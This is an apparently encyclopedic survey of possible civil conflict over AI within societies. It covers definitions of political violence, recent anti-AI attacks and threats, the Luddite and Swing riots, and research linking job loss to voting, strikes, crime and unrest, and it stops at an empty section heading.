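# Prospects of civil conflict within societies over AI development

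## What civil conflict over AI would mean

Civil conflict over AI is conflict within a country over the development, use or control of artificial intelligence. It can set citizens against companies, each other or their own government, and it is distinct from rivalry between countries over the technology. So far it has consisted of scattered sabotage, threats and a few attacks on people, alongside a much larger body of peaceful opposition. Researchers now ask whether it could grow into organized violence and, at the extreme, civil war.

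People ask about civil conflict over AI because the technology has advanced quickly. By December 2026 the strongest AI models can complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI.

Scholars began studying civil conflict over AI before much violence had occurred. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution, Artificial Intelligence, and Domestic Conflict* (Hunter, Albert and colleagues, 2023) uses interviews with ten experts and research in political science, sociology and economics to examine how AI might feed civil conflict and domestic terrorism by upsetting labor markets and political alliances. In April 2026, there was a shooting at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center and a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.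 In May, the Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, reported that direct threats had risen against AI developers and against the policymakers and companies behind new data centers. Online, its researchers most often encountered threats to sabotage data centers. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) followed in October, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

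### From protest to civil war

Political violence is the use or threat of force against people or property for a political end. Many researchers use the term only for violence by groups. *Political violence in democracies* (2025), a review by Ruggeri, Daxecker and Prasad, treats it as collective violence, and ACLED, an organization that records political violence and demonstrations worldwide, defines it as the use of force by a group. The broader definition fits conflict over AI better, because some of the attackers so far appear to have acted alone. Conflict can range from lawful protest through civil disobedience, riot, sabotage, terrorism and insurgency to civil war, and each form requires something that the one before it does not.

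A lawful protest needs only people who agree and are free to meet. ACLED records a protest when three or more people demonstrate in public without using violence, even if others use violence against them. It leaves out strikes unless the strikers also demonstrate. Residents who march against a data center can usually also seek to settle their grievance through courts, elections, hearings, regulation and bargaining.

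Civil disobedience adds deliberate lawbreaking, usually in the open, so it needs people who will risk arrest. Protesters might sit in the gateway of a construction site and wait for the police to carry them off. ACLED has no separate category for civil disobedience. If the police arrest the protesters, it records a "protest with intervention". If the protesters block the road with barricades or burning tires, it records a violent demonstration, which it counts as a riot.

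In a riot, three or more people fight or destroy things. A riot needs no plan or leader, and many begin as peaceful protests. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported in September that protesters had ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn data centers. ACLED would count this as a riot if at least three people took part.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to property or infrastructure to stop or punish an activity, usually without intent to injure. It takes fewer people than a riot but more preparation, because saboteurs must choose a target, learn how to disable it and avoid capture. It is also easy to miss in conflict data. Depending on the context, ACLED records a Molotov cocktail attack as a riot or as a "strategic development", a category that also includes arrests and peace agreements, rather than grouping it with grenades and bombs. A search of its records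 for explosions would therefore miss a firebomb at an AI company.

Terrorism is planned violence, or the threat of it, by non-state actors who seek a political effect by spreading fear beyond the immediate victims. One person can commit it, so it takes fewer people than a riot, though more commitment.

The line between sabotage and terrorism is disputed. Byman and McCabe (2025) explain in *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism* that the FBI's definition can include attacks on property alone. The CSIS database they work on generally excludes riots and most attacks not meant to hurt anyone. Many databases therefore omit the hundreds of attacks that the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front made on logging operations, construction sites and laboratories. CSIS does include serious property damage when the history of an issue makes it an implied threat to life, and most of the cases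 it has included on that ground were arson at religious institutions, abortion-related targets and political offices. Data centers have no such history yet. If attacks on people who work in AI became common, a fire at an empty site would start to look like a threat to the staff, and could then be classed as terrorism rather than sabotage.

An insurgency needs an organization that lasts: members, money, weapons and a political program, all of which have to survive the state's attempts to break them up. Here the main reference is the armed conflict dataset kept by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, which reaches back to 1946. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, sets out the test for an armed conflict between a state and a group within it:

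- The government stands on one side, and on the other stands an organization that has announced a name for itself. Spontaneous violence does not count.
- The two sides state incompatible positions about government or territory.
- Fighting between them causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year.

Uppsala's threshold of 25 deaths in a calendar year is low enough for a single event to meet it, as the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland did in 1998. But Uppsala counts deaths separately for each rebel group's fight with the government, so if two groups each fight the government and 20 people die in each set of clashes, it records no armed conflict that year. Thirty deaths between November and February might not count either, because they could be split so that neither calendar year reaches 25. ACLED sets no minimum number of deaths for a battle, so its data could include an exchange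 of fire between a militia and the police that never appears in Uppsala's.

Some conflicts fall between a riot and a war with a rebel army. *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) introduced a dataset of cases in which informally organized civilians challenge a state over government or territory, with at least 25 casualties in a year. A deadly uprising against a government's handling of AI would fit this category if nobody had formed a named armed group.

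Civil war is the same kind of fighting on a larger scale. The Uppsala and Oslo researchers call a conflict a war in any year when it causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths. To reach that level, rebels have to replace their losses and keep fighting after the army responds. The threshold is a convention. Our World in Data explains that some datasets set it at 500 deaths, some add up deaths over the whole conflict, and some include disputes in which nobody died. Uppsala University counted thirteen wars in 2025, the most since 1992, a count that includes the war between Russia and Ukraine as well as wars within countries.

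Disputes can skip steps on this scale, and most never get far up it. The two liberation fronts carried out arson and sabotage in the United States for years without becoming an insurgency.

### When a conflict is "over AI"

A conflict is over AI when the dispute is about whether to build AI, who may use it and for what, who owns it, or who bears the harm it causes. A bomber who asks a chatbot about explosives uses AI as a tool, but the dispute behind the bombing may be about religion or a border. The use of AI as a tool is relevant to civil conflict over AI only where it changes how easily one side can fight.

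One rough test of whether an attack is over AI is whether the attackers would have had the same demand and target without it. Citing AI as a complaint is not enough. AlterNet, relaying a report in The Guardian, lists among recent incidents an attack on a San Diego mosque by two self-described "ecofascists" who cited "AI slop" (mass-produced, low-quality AI content). Without AI, they would probably still have had their other complaints and the same target.

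Cases are harder to classify when AI is central but mixed with other causes. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to a construction site at Meudon, near Paris, where Equinix was building a data center campus for AI training. According to *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), the cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, claiming that it works with the military industry behind AI systems used in Gaza and in border control. Researchers would code the fire as an attack on AI if they went by its target, and as anarchist or left-wing if they went by the attackers' ideology. If they went by the cause in the cell's statement, they might file it under the war in Gaza, but the label for that category is also unsettled. Byman and McCabe note that CSIS has traditionally treated pro-Palestinian violence as "ethnonationalist", although much recent hostility to Israel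 is closer to the left. CSIS records only incidents in the United States, and its rule on property might exclude a similar fire even there.

The test also gives a mixed result here. The cell chose the site because of what it believed AI would do there, but a group so opposed to war and surveillance could have burned another military supplier instead. Recording both motives is sensible. CSIS already does something similar for single-issue violence, such as attacks over abortion or animal rights, by entering the narrow cause in a second field beside the broad ideology.

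This ambiguity matters because the totals are small. CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* used a dataset of 750 attacks and plots between January 1994 and July 2025, or about 24 a year. Changing whether five incidents count as "anti-AI" would therefore affect about a fifth of a typical year's total. Often no motive is identified at all. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) could tie only 48 percent of that year's incidents to an extremist ideology or to a subculture of nihilistic violence. Lubrano writes that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, because existing databases put them in categories like "anarchist" or "right-wing". A reported rise in anti-AI violence could therefore come from new attacks or from reclassifying attacks that were previously counted under other categories.

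At the top of the scale, the data would show almost nothing of AI's role. The Uppsala and Oslo researchers record whether the parties claim to be fighting over government or territory, and Pettersson warns that this "says nothing about why the parties are fighting". If an armed group wanted only to close data centers, its fight would not meet the definition, however many people died. If the group also demanded a new government, the researchers would record its war as a conflict over government, with no mention of AI.

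### The disputes that could turn violent

Five disputes over AI could plausibly lead to violence.

- **Jobs.** Workers may blame AI, and the companies that sell or adopt it, for displacement, the loss of work because a machine or program now does it.
- **Data centers.** Communities near proposed sites object to the cost, the environmental burden and the effect on daily life.
- **Extinction.** Some people believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and a few may conclude that this justifies force against those who build it.
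- **State surveillance and warfare.** Opponents of AI in policing and war have targets close at hand, and Washington Examiner's *They’re firebombing CEOs and shooting at local officials* cites a Guardian count of at least 33 apparent anti-surveillance actions against Flock Safety cameras in 23 US states.
- **Control of AI.** Companies, governments and political factions may struggle over who commands the most capable systems.

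Only a struggle over control is, on its face, about who governs. Each of the other four would have to become a fight over the government itself before researchers could count it as an armed conflict.

### Grievance and opportunity

Researchers explain political violence in two broad ways. One starts from grievance, meaning a real or perceived harm that people consider unjust and blame on someone. Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the classic statement of this view, traces rebellion to the gap between what people think they deserve and what they expect to get. A researcher applying this view to AI would look at layoffs, electricity bills and fear, and at whether people think anyone in authority is listening.

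The other family of theories explains civil war by opportunity and capacity. Its proponents observe that nearly every country has aggrieved people but few have civil wars. They attribute the difference to conditions that make fighting possible, such as recruits with little to lose, money, weapons, places to hide, and a weak army or police force. James Fearon and David Laitin argued in 2003 that poverty and weak states predict civil war better than ethnic or religious division does. On this view, the first question about a country with widespread grievances is whether anyone in it could sustain a fight against the state.

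Each family is most useful for explaining a different level of conflict. A lone attacker needs few resources, so an attack depends almost entirely on motive. An insurgency needs hundreds or thousands of people and a way to feed and arm them, so capacity matters far more. A rich country with a strong police force and widespread resentment of AI could see many protests, some sabotage and an occasional attack on a person without any prospect of an insurgency.

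Anger by itself is a poor predictor even of lone attacks, because anger is common and attacks are rare. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) points out that in Indianapolis, many of the councilman's constituents spoke out against the data center and only one turned to violence. Suppose that 50 million adults in a country resent AI and that ten of them attack someone over it in a given year. The chance that any one resentful person attacks that year is then one in five million. This is the base rate, the frequency of attacks before considering any particular warning sign. A sign that made an attack a thousand times more likely would raise the chance to one in 5,000, and police who acted on it would be wrong about 4,999 times out of 5,000.

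Forecasts for a whole country have the same problem. If the number of resentful people doubled, attacks might double, or they might stay the same because the people ready to attack were already resentful. Polls that measure only resentment cannot distinguish between these two cases.

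## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The best-documented violence over labor-saving machines took place in England between 1811 and 1832. Textile workers known as Luddites broke knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms, mostly in 1811 and 1812. Farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots, which began in 1830. Neither movement became a civil war, but both involved large groups, often with their neighbors' support, unlike the scattered attacks over AI so far.

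### The Luddites

The campaign began among the stockingers of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, who knitted stockings on hand-operated frames in village workshops. Many rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who gave them work. They accepted the frame itself, which was about two centuries old. Griffin explains in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that they objected to low piece rates, payment in goods instead of cash, and the hiring of workers who had not served an apprenticeship. They also objected to wide frames, on which hosiers made "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a broad piece of knitting and sewn together.

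Textile workers had tried legal channels first. In 1809 Parliament repealed the law against hiring unapprenticed workers in the woolen trades. Weavers responded with mass petitions, one reportedly carrying more than 130,000 signatures, but got almost nothing. In late 1810 trade slumped while food prices rose.

The early attacks were restrained. In February and March 1811, stocking knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, broke into workshops and took the jack-wires out of the frames. They damaged nothing, and left the wires in churches as security for the hosiers' good behavior. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March knitters gathered in Nottingham to complain, magistrates dispersed them, and that night some of the knitters destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold. A promise of higher rates briefly calmed the area. In November a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell, where the defenders shot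 one attacker dead. The rest got in and broke every wide frame, but left the standard ones alone. Attackers later broke standard frames too, if the owner paid reduced rates or had women working them. Historians usually estimate that attackers broke about 1,000 frames in the region during the first year.

In the West Riding of Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, highly skilled men who trimmed the raised surface of woolen cloth with hand shears. They objected to the shearing frame itself, because it could replace them. In Lancashire and Cheshire, handloom weavers attacked factories that used steam-powered looms. Miners and carters joined them, and it was often hard to tell an attack on looms from a riot over food.

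The Luddites sent threatening letters in the name of a fictitious leader, General Ludd. The name came from Ned Lud, who had supposedly smashed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. A letter seized by a spy suggests some contact between Nottingham and Huddersfield, but most of the organizing was local. Small groups went out at night in disguise, and the men could trust each other because they shared a trade, a village and often a family. Nottingham's officials and hosiers set up a £2,000 reward fund, but according to *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952), nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite.

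In Yorkshire the violence moved from machines to people within ten weeks. The croppers broke their first shearing frames near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812. By early April they had destroyed most of the frames outside the largest mills or frightened the owners into dismantling them. About 300 men wrecked one of the large mills, at Horbury, on 9 April, but a few nights later soldiers and workers defending William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds killed two attackers. The croppers then decided to kill mill owners. Cartwright survived an attempt on his life. On 28 April, as Navickas recounts in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task–scapes' in 1812*, Luddites shot the mill owner William Horsfall dead on the road over Crosland Moor. The move from mills to their owners is an early example of target substitution, in which attackers shift from well-protected targets to easier ones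 that stand for the same grievance. Over the following weeks armed bands raided houses for weapons, swore secret oaths and drilled on the moors.

### The Frame Breaking Act

The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808. It also sought a harsher penalty for frame-breaking, which an act of 1788 punished with up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. In February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill to make it a capital crime to destroy or damage a stocking or lace frame, or to enter a property intending to do so. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, but Parliament passed it by a large majority, and it became law on 20 March.

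The act seems to have had little direct effect. Frame-breaking in Nottinghamshire was already nearly over, and judges apparently sentenced nobody to death under the new law, because older statutes already allowed hanging for murder, robbery or an attack on a mill. Judges used those statutes at York in January 1813, where the government tried more than 60 men. Thirty went free and 17 were hanged, three of them for Horsfall's murder. Estimates of the number of Luddites hanged across all regions run as high as 60 or 70. Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation for life in 1814, then restored it in 1817.

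### The Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from the rest of the plant. Laborers did this work by hand with a flail and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

The riots began on 24 August 1830 at Wingmore, in Kent, where about two dozen men destroyed a machine. They had warned local farmers to stop using their machines, and attacked only those who refused. Magistrates eventually tried members of the group and sentenced them to four days in jail, although the maximum was seven years' transportation. Laborers elsewhere took the sentence as approval. By late November the riots had spread across southern England and into East Anglia, accompanied by arson and by letters signed "Swing", another invented leader.

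As well as breaking machines, the rioters demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes. Some asked farmers to pay them for breaking the machines. Where threshing machines were rare, rioters pulled down workhouses instead. Farmers who wanted lower tithes often supported the rioters, and in one Wiltshire district farmers set their own machines outside for the crowd to destroy. The rioters threatened many people and drove some poor-law officials out of their parishes, but they are not known to have killed anyone.

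More than 3,000 incidents took place across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The government set up special courts in five counties. Griffin counts 227 death sentences there, while other historians count 252. The judges commuted nearly all of them. Nationwide, 1,976 cases led to 19 executions, 644 prison terms and 505 transportations.

### Did the machines cause the riots?

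Bad harvests, poverty, poor relief and news of revolution in France could all help to explain the riots of 1830. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to isolate the effect of threshing machines. No census of the machines exists, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned them, usually for the sale or lease of a farm. They added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture and matched the combined records to a database of the riots.

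The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one or more. After adjusting for population density, the share of people in farming, distance from the first riot and other factors, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

That association could still be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or some other condition, such as poverty, may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected who bought machines but had no other connection to unrest, and chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes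 with no heavy soil, and fewer than half as many riots.

The comparison is valid only if the two kinds of parish were otherwise alike. They had similar occupations, population densities and levels of unrest before 1830. They also spent similar amounts per head on poor relief. This is the best evidence that poverty does not explain the result, but the figures cover only 1,251 parishes. Soil might still have affected riots in some other way, for example if wheat farms treated their laborers differently.

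Using soil in this way, Caprettini and Voth estimate that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots over three years. That number is implausibly high for a parish with a handful of farms, and much of its size probably comes from missing data. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the advertisements missed eight of every nine machines everywhere, the estimate would shrink to about 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still a large effect.

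The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to one of 15 manufacturing centers as in the remoter half, probably because laborers could leave for work in the towns. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, on which laborers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. *Rage against the machines* (2018), an earlier policy brief by the same economists, also reports that the association was weaker in parishes with more generous poor relief. These comparisons are more tentative, since the first two do not use the soil method and the brief describes its evidence on relief as suggestive.

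### Did machine-breaking delay the machines?

Machine-breaking probably did slow the adoption of machines in the countryside. According to Griffin, threshing machines did not return to general use in many districts until the early 1840s, and farmers who replaced theirs risked arson. Caprettini and Voth reported in 2018 that farmers in riot areas later installed fewer new machines of any kind, and that inventors took out fewer patents near the riots than farther away, a pattern absent before 1830. The 2020 article does not include this result, so it deserves less weight than the findings on what caused the riots.

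Textile workers had more mixed results. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny out of wide use there until the late 1780s, and attacks by Wiltshire shearmen in 1802 delayed shearing frames for several years. The Luddites could not stop the large northern mills, whose owners could afford to replace machines and had the army to guard them. Hobsbawm also warned that many employers disliked the new machines themselves, so nobody can tell how much of any delay the workers caused.

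### Bargaining or insurrection?

Historians disagree about what the Luddites wanted. Hobsbawm called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Scattered, badly paid workers with no strike fund could not easily stop production by refusing to work, but a broken machine stayed idle even if others were willing to run it. In the 1740s, for example, Northumberland miners burned machinery at the pits and won a sizable raise, though they did not object to the machinery itself. On this view, workers used violence to reach a settlement and could stop once the employer paid.

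In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson placed the Luddites in a tradition of secret political organization dating back to the Black Lamp, an alleged conspiracy in Yorkshire around 1802, and argued that their movement came close to revolution in the north. The oaths, drilling and raids for arms support this view. But much of the evidence came from spies and informers, who had reason to exaggerate, and critics such as Malcolm Thomis have held that the Luddites' aims were mostly industrial.

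Recent historians give more weight to local differences. The East Midlands fits Hobsbawm's account well, and Yorkshire after April 1812 is the best case for Thompson's. Navickas shows how much further fear spread than the attacks did. Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, wrote in his diary in April 1812 that many of his neighbors had taken down their threshing machines because of rumors. He thought this would only give laborers the idea of attacking the machines. He kept his own running, and nobody attacked it.

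### Why the violence ended

Troops and trials broke up the Luddite groups, but conditions also improved. In June 1812 the government withdrew wartime trade restrictions that manufacturers blamed for the slump. Wheat had cost twice its 1790s average in May 1812, but it became cheaper after the good harvest of 1813. In 1830 troops and mass arrests again did much to end the unrest. Many farmers also raised wages and gave up their machines, though they often cut wages again once the danger had passed.

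Political reform came later and helped the rioters only indirectly. In the 1831 election, voters near the riots moved toward candidates who favored parliamentary reform, and the Reform Act followed in 1832. The Act gave the vote to more of the middle class but to very few laborers.

None of this would meet the Uppsala test for an armed conflict. "General Ludd" was a shared pen name rather than an organization, and most of the demands concerned wages and machines, not the government. Known deaths in clashes were probably fewer than 25 in any year. The Luddites also lacked the means for an insurgency, with few weapons, no money and no territory, and the army stayed loyal.

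Some men from the same districts later tried to overthrow the government. In 1817 Jeremiah Brandreth, an unemployed stockinger and probably a former Luddite, led a few hundred men in a rising at Pentrich, in Derbyshire, and soldiers quickly scattered them. In 1820 about 2,000 armed men approached Huddersfield and then went home without attacking. The rebels' demands were political and did not concern machines. Some may have joined because of grievances over work, but they lacked the means to fight an army, and the risings collapsed almost at once.

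### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI often invoke the Luddites. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on existential risk from AI, treats them as an aid to thinking about organized resistance, without predicting that history will repeat. The comparison depends on four features of the English case that AI shares only in part.

A stockinger could walk to the frame that was undercutting him and break it. Its owner lived close enough to be frightened and could grant what the stockinger wanted. A translator who loses work to an AI model has no such machine to break, because the model may run in several data centers, some of them abroad, and damaging one would put little pressure on the client who stopped paying her. The comparison better fits people who live beside a data center, because they can reach what they object to and local officials can refuse it.

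Croppers lived near each other and had long acted together, and in much of southern England most men in a village depended on the same winter work. Caprettini and Voth, writing in 2020 before AI could do much office work, contrast this with recent technologies, which they say displaced small parts of the workforce gradually. AI may now threaten more people than the threshing machine did, but they are spread over many occupations and places, which makes collective violence harder to organize. Moving to a factory town eased the pressure in 1830 because factories needed workers, but moving would help much less if AI also did the new jobs. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs.

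Most of the rioters had no vote, and trade unions were illegal until 1824. Workers in today's democracies can vote and join unions, which gives them easier ways to apply pressure. But the vote may not prevent violence if it changes nothing. In 1778 the stockingers' association in Nottingham helped elect a sympathetic member of Parliament. When Parliament rejected a bill to regulate their wages, the stockingers destroyed some 300 frames belonging to a hosier who had testified against them.

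The machines also spread slowly. Farmers in West Sussex had used threshing machines for almost 40 years before rioters attacked the machines there in 1830, and the main change in that time was in the state of the rural economy. An employer can adopt AI software in days, so workers have less time to find other jobs, but they also have less chance to stop the software while it is still rare. If unrest over AI followed the English pattern, it would be most likely in a recession, and people might attack systems that had already been in use for years.

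## How job losses lead to unrest, and how often

A worker who loses a job to AI loses income and often social standing. For the loss to cause unrest, the worker has to blame someone and act on that blame, whether by voting, striking or rioting. Some people turn to crime instead, with no political aim. Researchers have measured parts of this process for factory robots, foreign competition, mass layoffs and government spending cuts. They know much less about AI, because it has been widely used at work for only a few years.

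### Income and status

Most people who lose a job find another, but the search can be slow and the new job often pays less. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis, workers displaced by AI are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and those aged 35 and older are affected most (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

Status is harder to measure. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, in *The politics of social status* (2017), used surveys from developed democracies in which people placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing. People who chose a low step were more likely to support the populist right. Since the late 1980s, men without a university degree had fallen on the ladder relative to other people in many of these countries. These are correlations, and some people may feel looked down on because of political views they already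 hold.

Benefits can replace lost wages, but not the social standing that comes with a job. *What is Work For?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 6,000 people and groups workers by what they value in a job. Those who cared most about status or community were more worried that AI would threaten their own jobs, while those who worked mainly for the pay were more worried about AI's effects on society.

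### Whom people blame

People who lose work to machines have often blamed something else. In three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. The information convinced them that automation was a threat but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

AI may be easier to blame than factory robots were. *What is Work For?* reports that the workers most likely to expect AI to replace them within ten years are in occupations where early evidence points to automation. Employers also now name AI when they announce job cuts. They may sometimes do this to make ordinary cost-cutting look forward-looking, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labor data do not support their explanation. But workers who are told that AI took their jobs will probably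 blame AI even if that is untrue.

### Votes

The best evidence on how automation affects voting comes from *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), which covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. The study estimates which jobs each person would probably have held in the labor market before robots spread, because a welder who had lost his job to a robot might now be driving a van. It combines these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was installing robots.

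People who were more exposed were more likely to vote for the radical right. A person at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than one at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. That is a large gap, since average support for these parties was about 5 percent. It remained after the researchers accounted for opposition to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, found that they felt less able to influence politics.

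Automation has pushed voters to the right, but it need not do so. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspected the decline of trade unions was part of the reason, though he was still collecting the data to test this.

Voting for an extreme party may give some angry people a lawful alternative to violence, but support for such parties and violence can also rise together. *Climate of Hate*, a study of Germany, found that far-right voting and right-wing hate crimes have similar correlates. A shift in votes toward extreme parties is therefore poor evidence that voting is replacing violence.

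### Strikes

New technology can also lead to strikes by the workers who gain from it. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) studied the spread of electricity through 2,470 Swedish parishes in the early twentieth century. Parishes that got electricity early might have been more strike-prone anyway, so the study focused on 192 that lay near a straight line between two large hydroelectric plants. The state connected these parishes because of their location, and they had not had significantly more strikes than other parishes beforehand.

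Access to the electricity grid raised the number of strikes by about 11 percent and the number of strikers by about 42 percent. Most of the increase came from strikes for higher pay or better conditions, which rose by almost 10 percent. Strikes against job losses or wage cuts rose by about 3 percent, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the two types rose by similar amounts. Strikes openly against machines were extremely rare. Electricity also increased the local workforce by about 11 percent and reduced the share of people in farming. Farm workers, whose jobs the new motors threatened, did not strike significantly more.

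The farm workers had little bargaining power, because a strike works when the employer needs the strikers, and employers no longer need the workers they have displaced. Strikes over AI are therefore most likely among people who fear displacement but are still hard to replace. Hollywood's screenwriters were in that position in 2023, when they struck for 148 days over pay, AI and other issues. They won a contract that limits how studios can use AI in scriptwriting.

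### Crime and armed groups

In Brazil, losing a job makes men more likely to commit crimes. In *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022) linked employment and court records for men in formal jobs from 2009 to 2017, and compared those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who kept theirs. Mass layoffs make the comparison fairer because a firm that dismisses hundreds of people at once is not reacting to one man's behavior.

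The laid-off men were 23 percent more likely to be prosecuted for a crime in the following year, and the difference lasted for at least four years. Crimes for economic gain rose by 43 percent and violent crimes by 17 percent. Crime also rose by 18 percent among sons who lived with the men, even though the sons' jobs and earnings had not changed. Among the laid-off men, the effect was concentrated in those who were young or had been in their jobs only a short time. It did not vary significantly with education or income.

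Unemployment insurance prevented the increase in crime while it lasted. Brazilian workers could claim it again only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff behind their previous claim, so the researchers compared men just above and just below that limit. In the first six months, men who qualified had a crime rate 21 percent lower than men who just missed out, enough to cancel the full effect of job loss. The benefit replaced about 80 percent of wages for up to five months, and crime rose as soon as it ran out. This suggests that men committed crimes because they had run out of money. Stress probably contributed too, since crimes with no financial motive also increased. The result may not hold in richer countries, since a Danish study cited by Britto and colleagues found that similar benefits had no effect on crime.

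In Mexico, job losses were followed by killings where criminal organizations could take advantage of the losses. *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima, 2018) studied 520 urban municipalities between 2007 and 2010. It predicted job losses from each municipality's original mix of industries and the growth of Chinese exports to the United States, where Mexican factories also sold their goods. Comparing killings with actual job losses would not show which caused which, because violence can also drive employers away.

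A fall in factory jobs equal to about 5 percent of the non-farm workforce raised the yearly rate of drug-related homicides by an estimated 5.4 per 100,000 people. The average increase across all the municipalities was 15 per 100,000. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from just below zero to almost 12. The effect on homicides of all kinds was clearer over the longer period from 1998 to 2013.

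Job losses had no effect on killings in the 144 municipalities with no drug trade at the start. In those with a major trafficking organization, the drug-related homicide rate rose by about 30 per 100,000, although this estimate is also very uncertain. Dell and colleagues think unemployment made it cheaper for traffickers to hire lookouts, which made local smuggling routes more profitable and worth fighting over. Cocaine seizures rose in the same places, which fits this explanation.

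But gangs can also fight for reasons other than job losses. Marginal Revolution's *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026) quotes a study of the North American trade agreement that took effect in 1994. Homicides along drug routes rose by 26 percent of their earlier average, apparently because open trade made trafficking more profitable. Changes in workers' job prospects could not explain the increase.

None of this was an uprising by the unemployed. Most victims of the drug killings were traffickers killed by other traffickers, and the killings were not aimed at the companies or governments behind the job losses. People in the Mexican states that lost more jobs became less likely to say that politicians improved their lives or that the country was democratic, but Dell and colleagues found no effect on whether the mayor's party lost power.

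### Budget cuts and riots

Unrest often follows the spending cuts governments make in a crisis. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that The New York Times reported each year in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. A country averaged fewer than 1.4 of these incidents a year when government spending was rising, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3 percent of GDP, and about four when it cut spending by 5 percent or more.

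Tax increases had little effect on unrest. Spending cuts also mattered more than recessions. For a country of 10 million people whose economy was shrinking by 2 percent, Ponticelli and Voth predict 0.1 incidents a year if the government cuts spending by 1 percent of GDP, and one incident a year if it cuts 10 percent. If the economy shrinks by 10 percent and the cut stays at 1 percent, they predict only 0.27. Governments may cut spending because a country is already in trouble. To allow for this, they looked at cuts that seemed to follow earlier decisions in neighboring countries, and found a similar pattern.

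The increase consisted mainly of demonstrations, riots and strikes. Assassinations and attempted coups contributed little. The link appeared only in democracies, perhaps because protesting in autocracies is riskier and gets less coverage in foreign newspapers. The finding suggests that AI could cause unrest indirectly. Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so large job losses could leave them short of money just as more people needed help. If they responded by cutting benefits, the cuts might provoke more unrest than the layoffs had.

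Nepal's youth protests of September 2025 involved far more violence, and jobs were only part of the cause. About a fifth of young Nepalis were unemployed and many others had gone abroad to work, but neither problem was new. The protests began after the government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. People were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children showing off their wealth. On 8 September police killed 19 people. The next day crowds burned the parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

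Rioters also burned a data center. A worldwide count of attacks on data centers might include it alongside attacks by opponents of AI, but the protesters' demands had nothing to do with AI. They were attacking buildings connected with the state and the elite. Similarly, people who lost their jobs to AI might direct their anger at a parliament rather than a data center.

### Where job losses have led to violence

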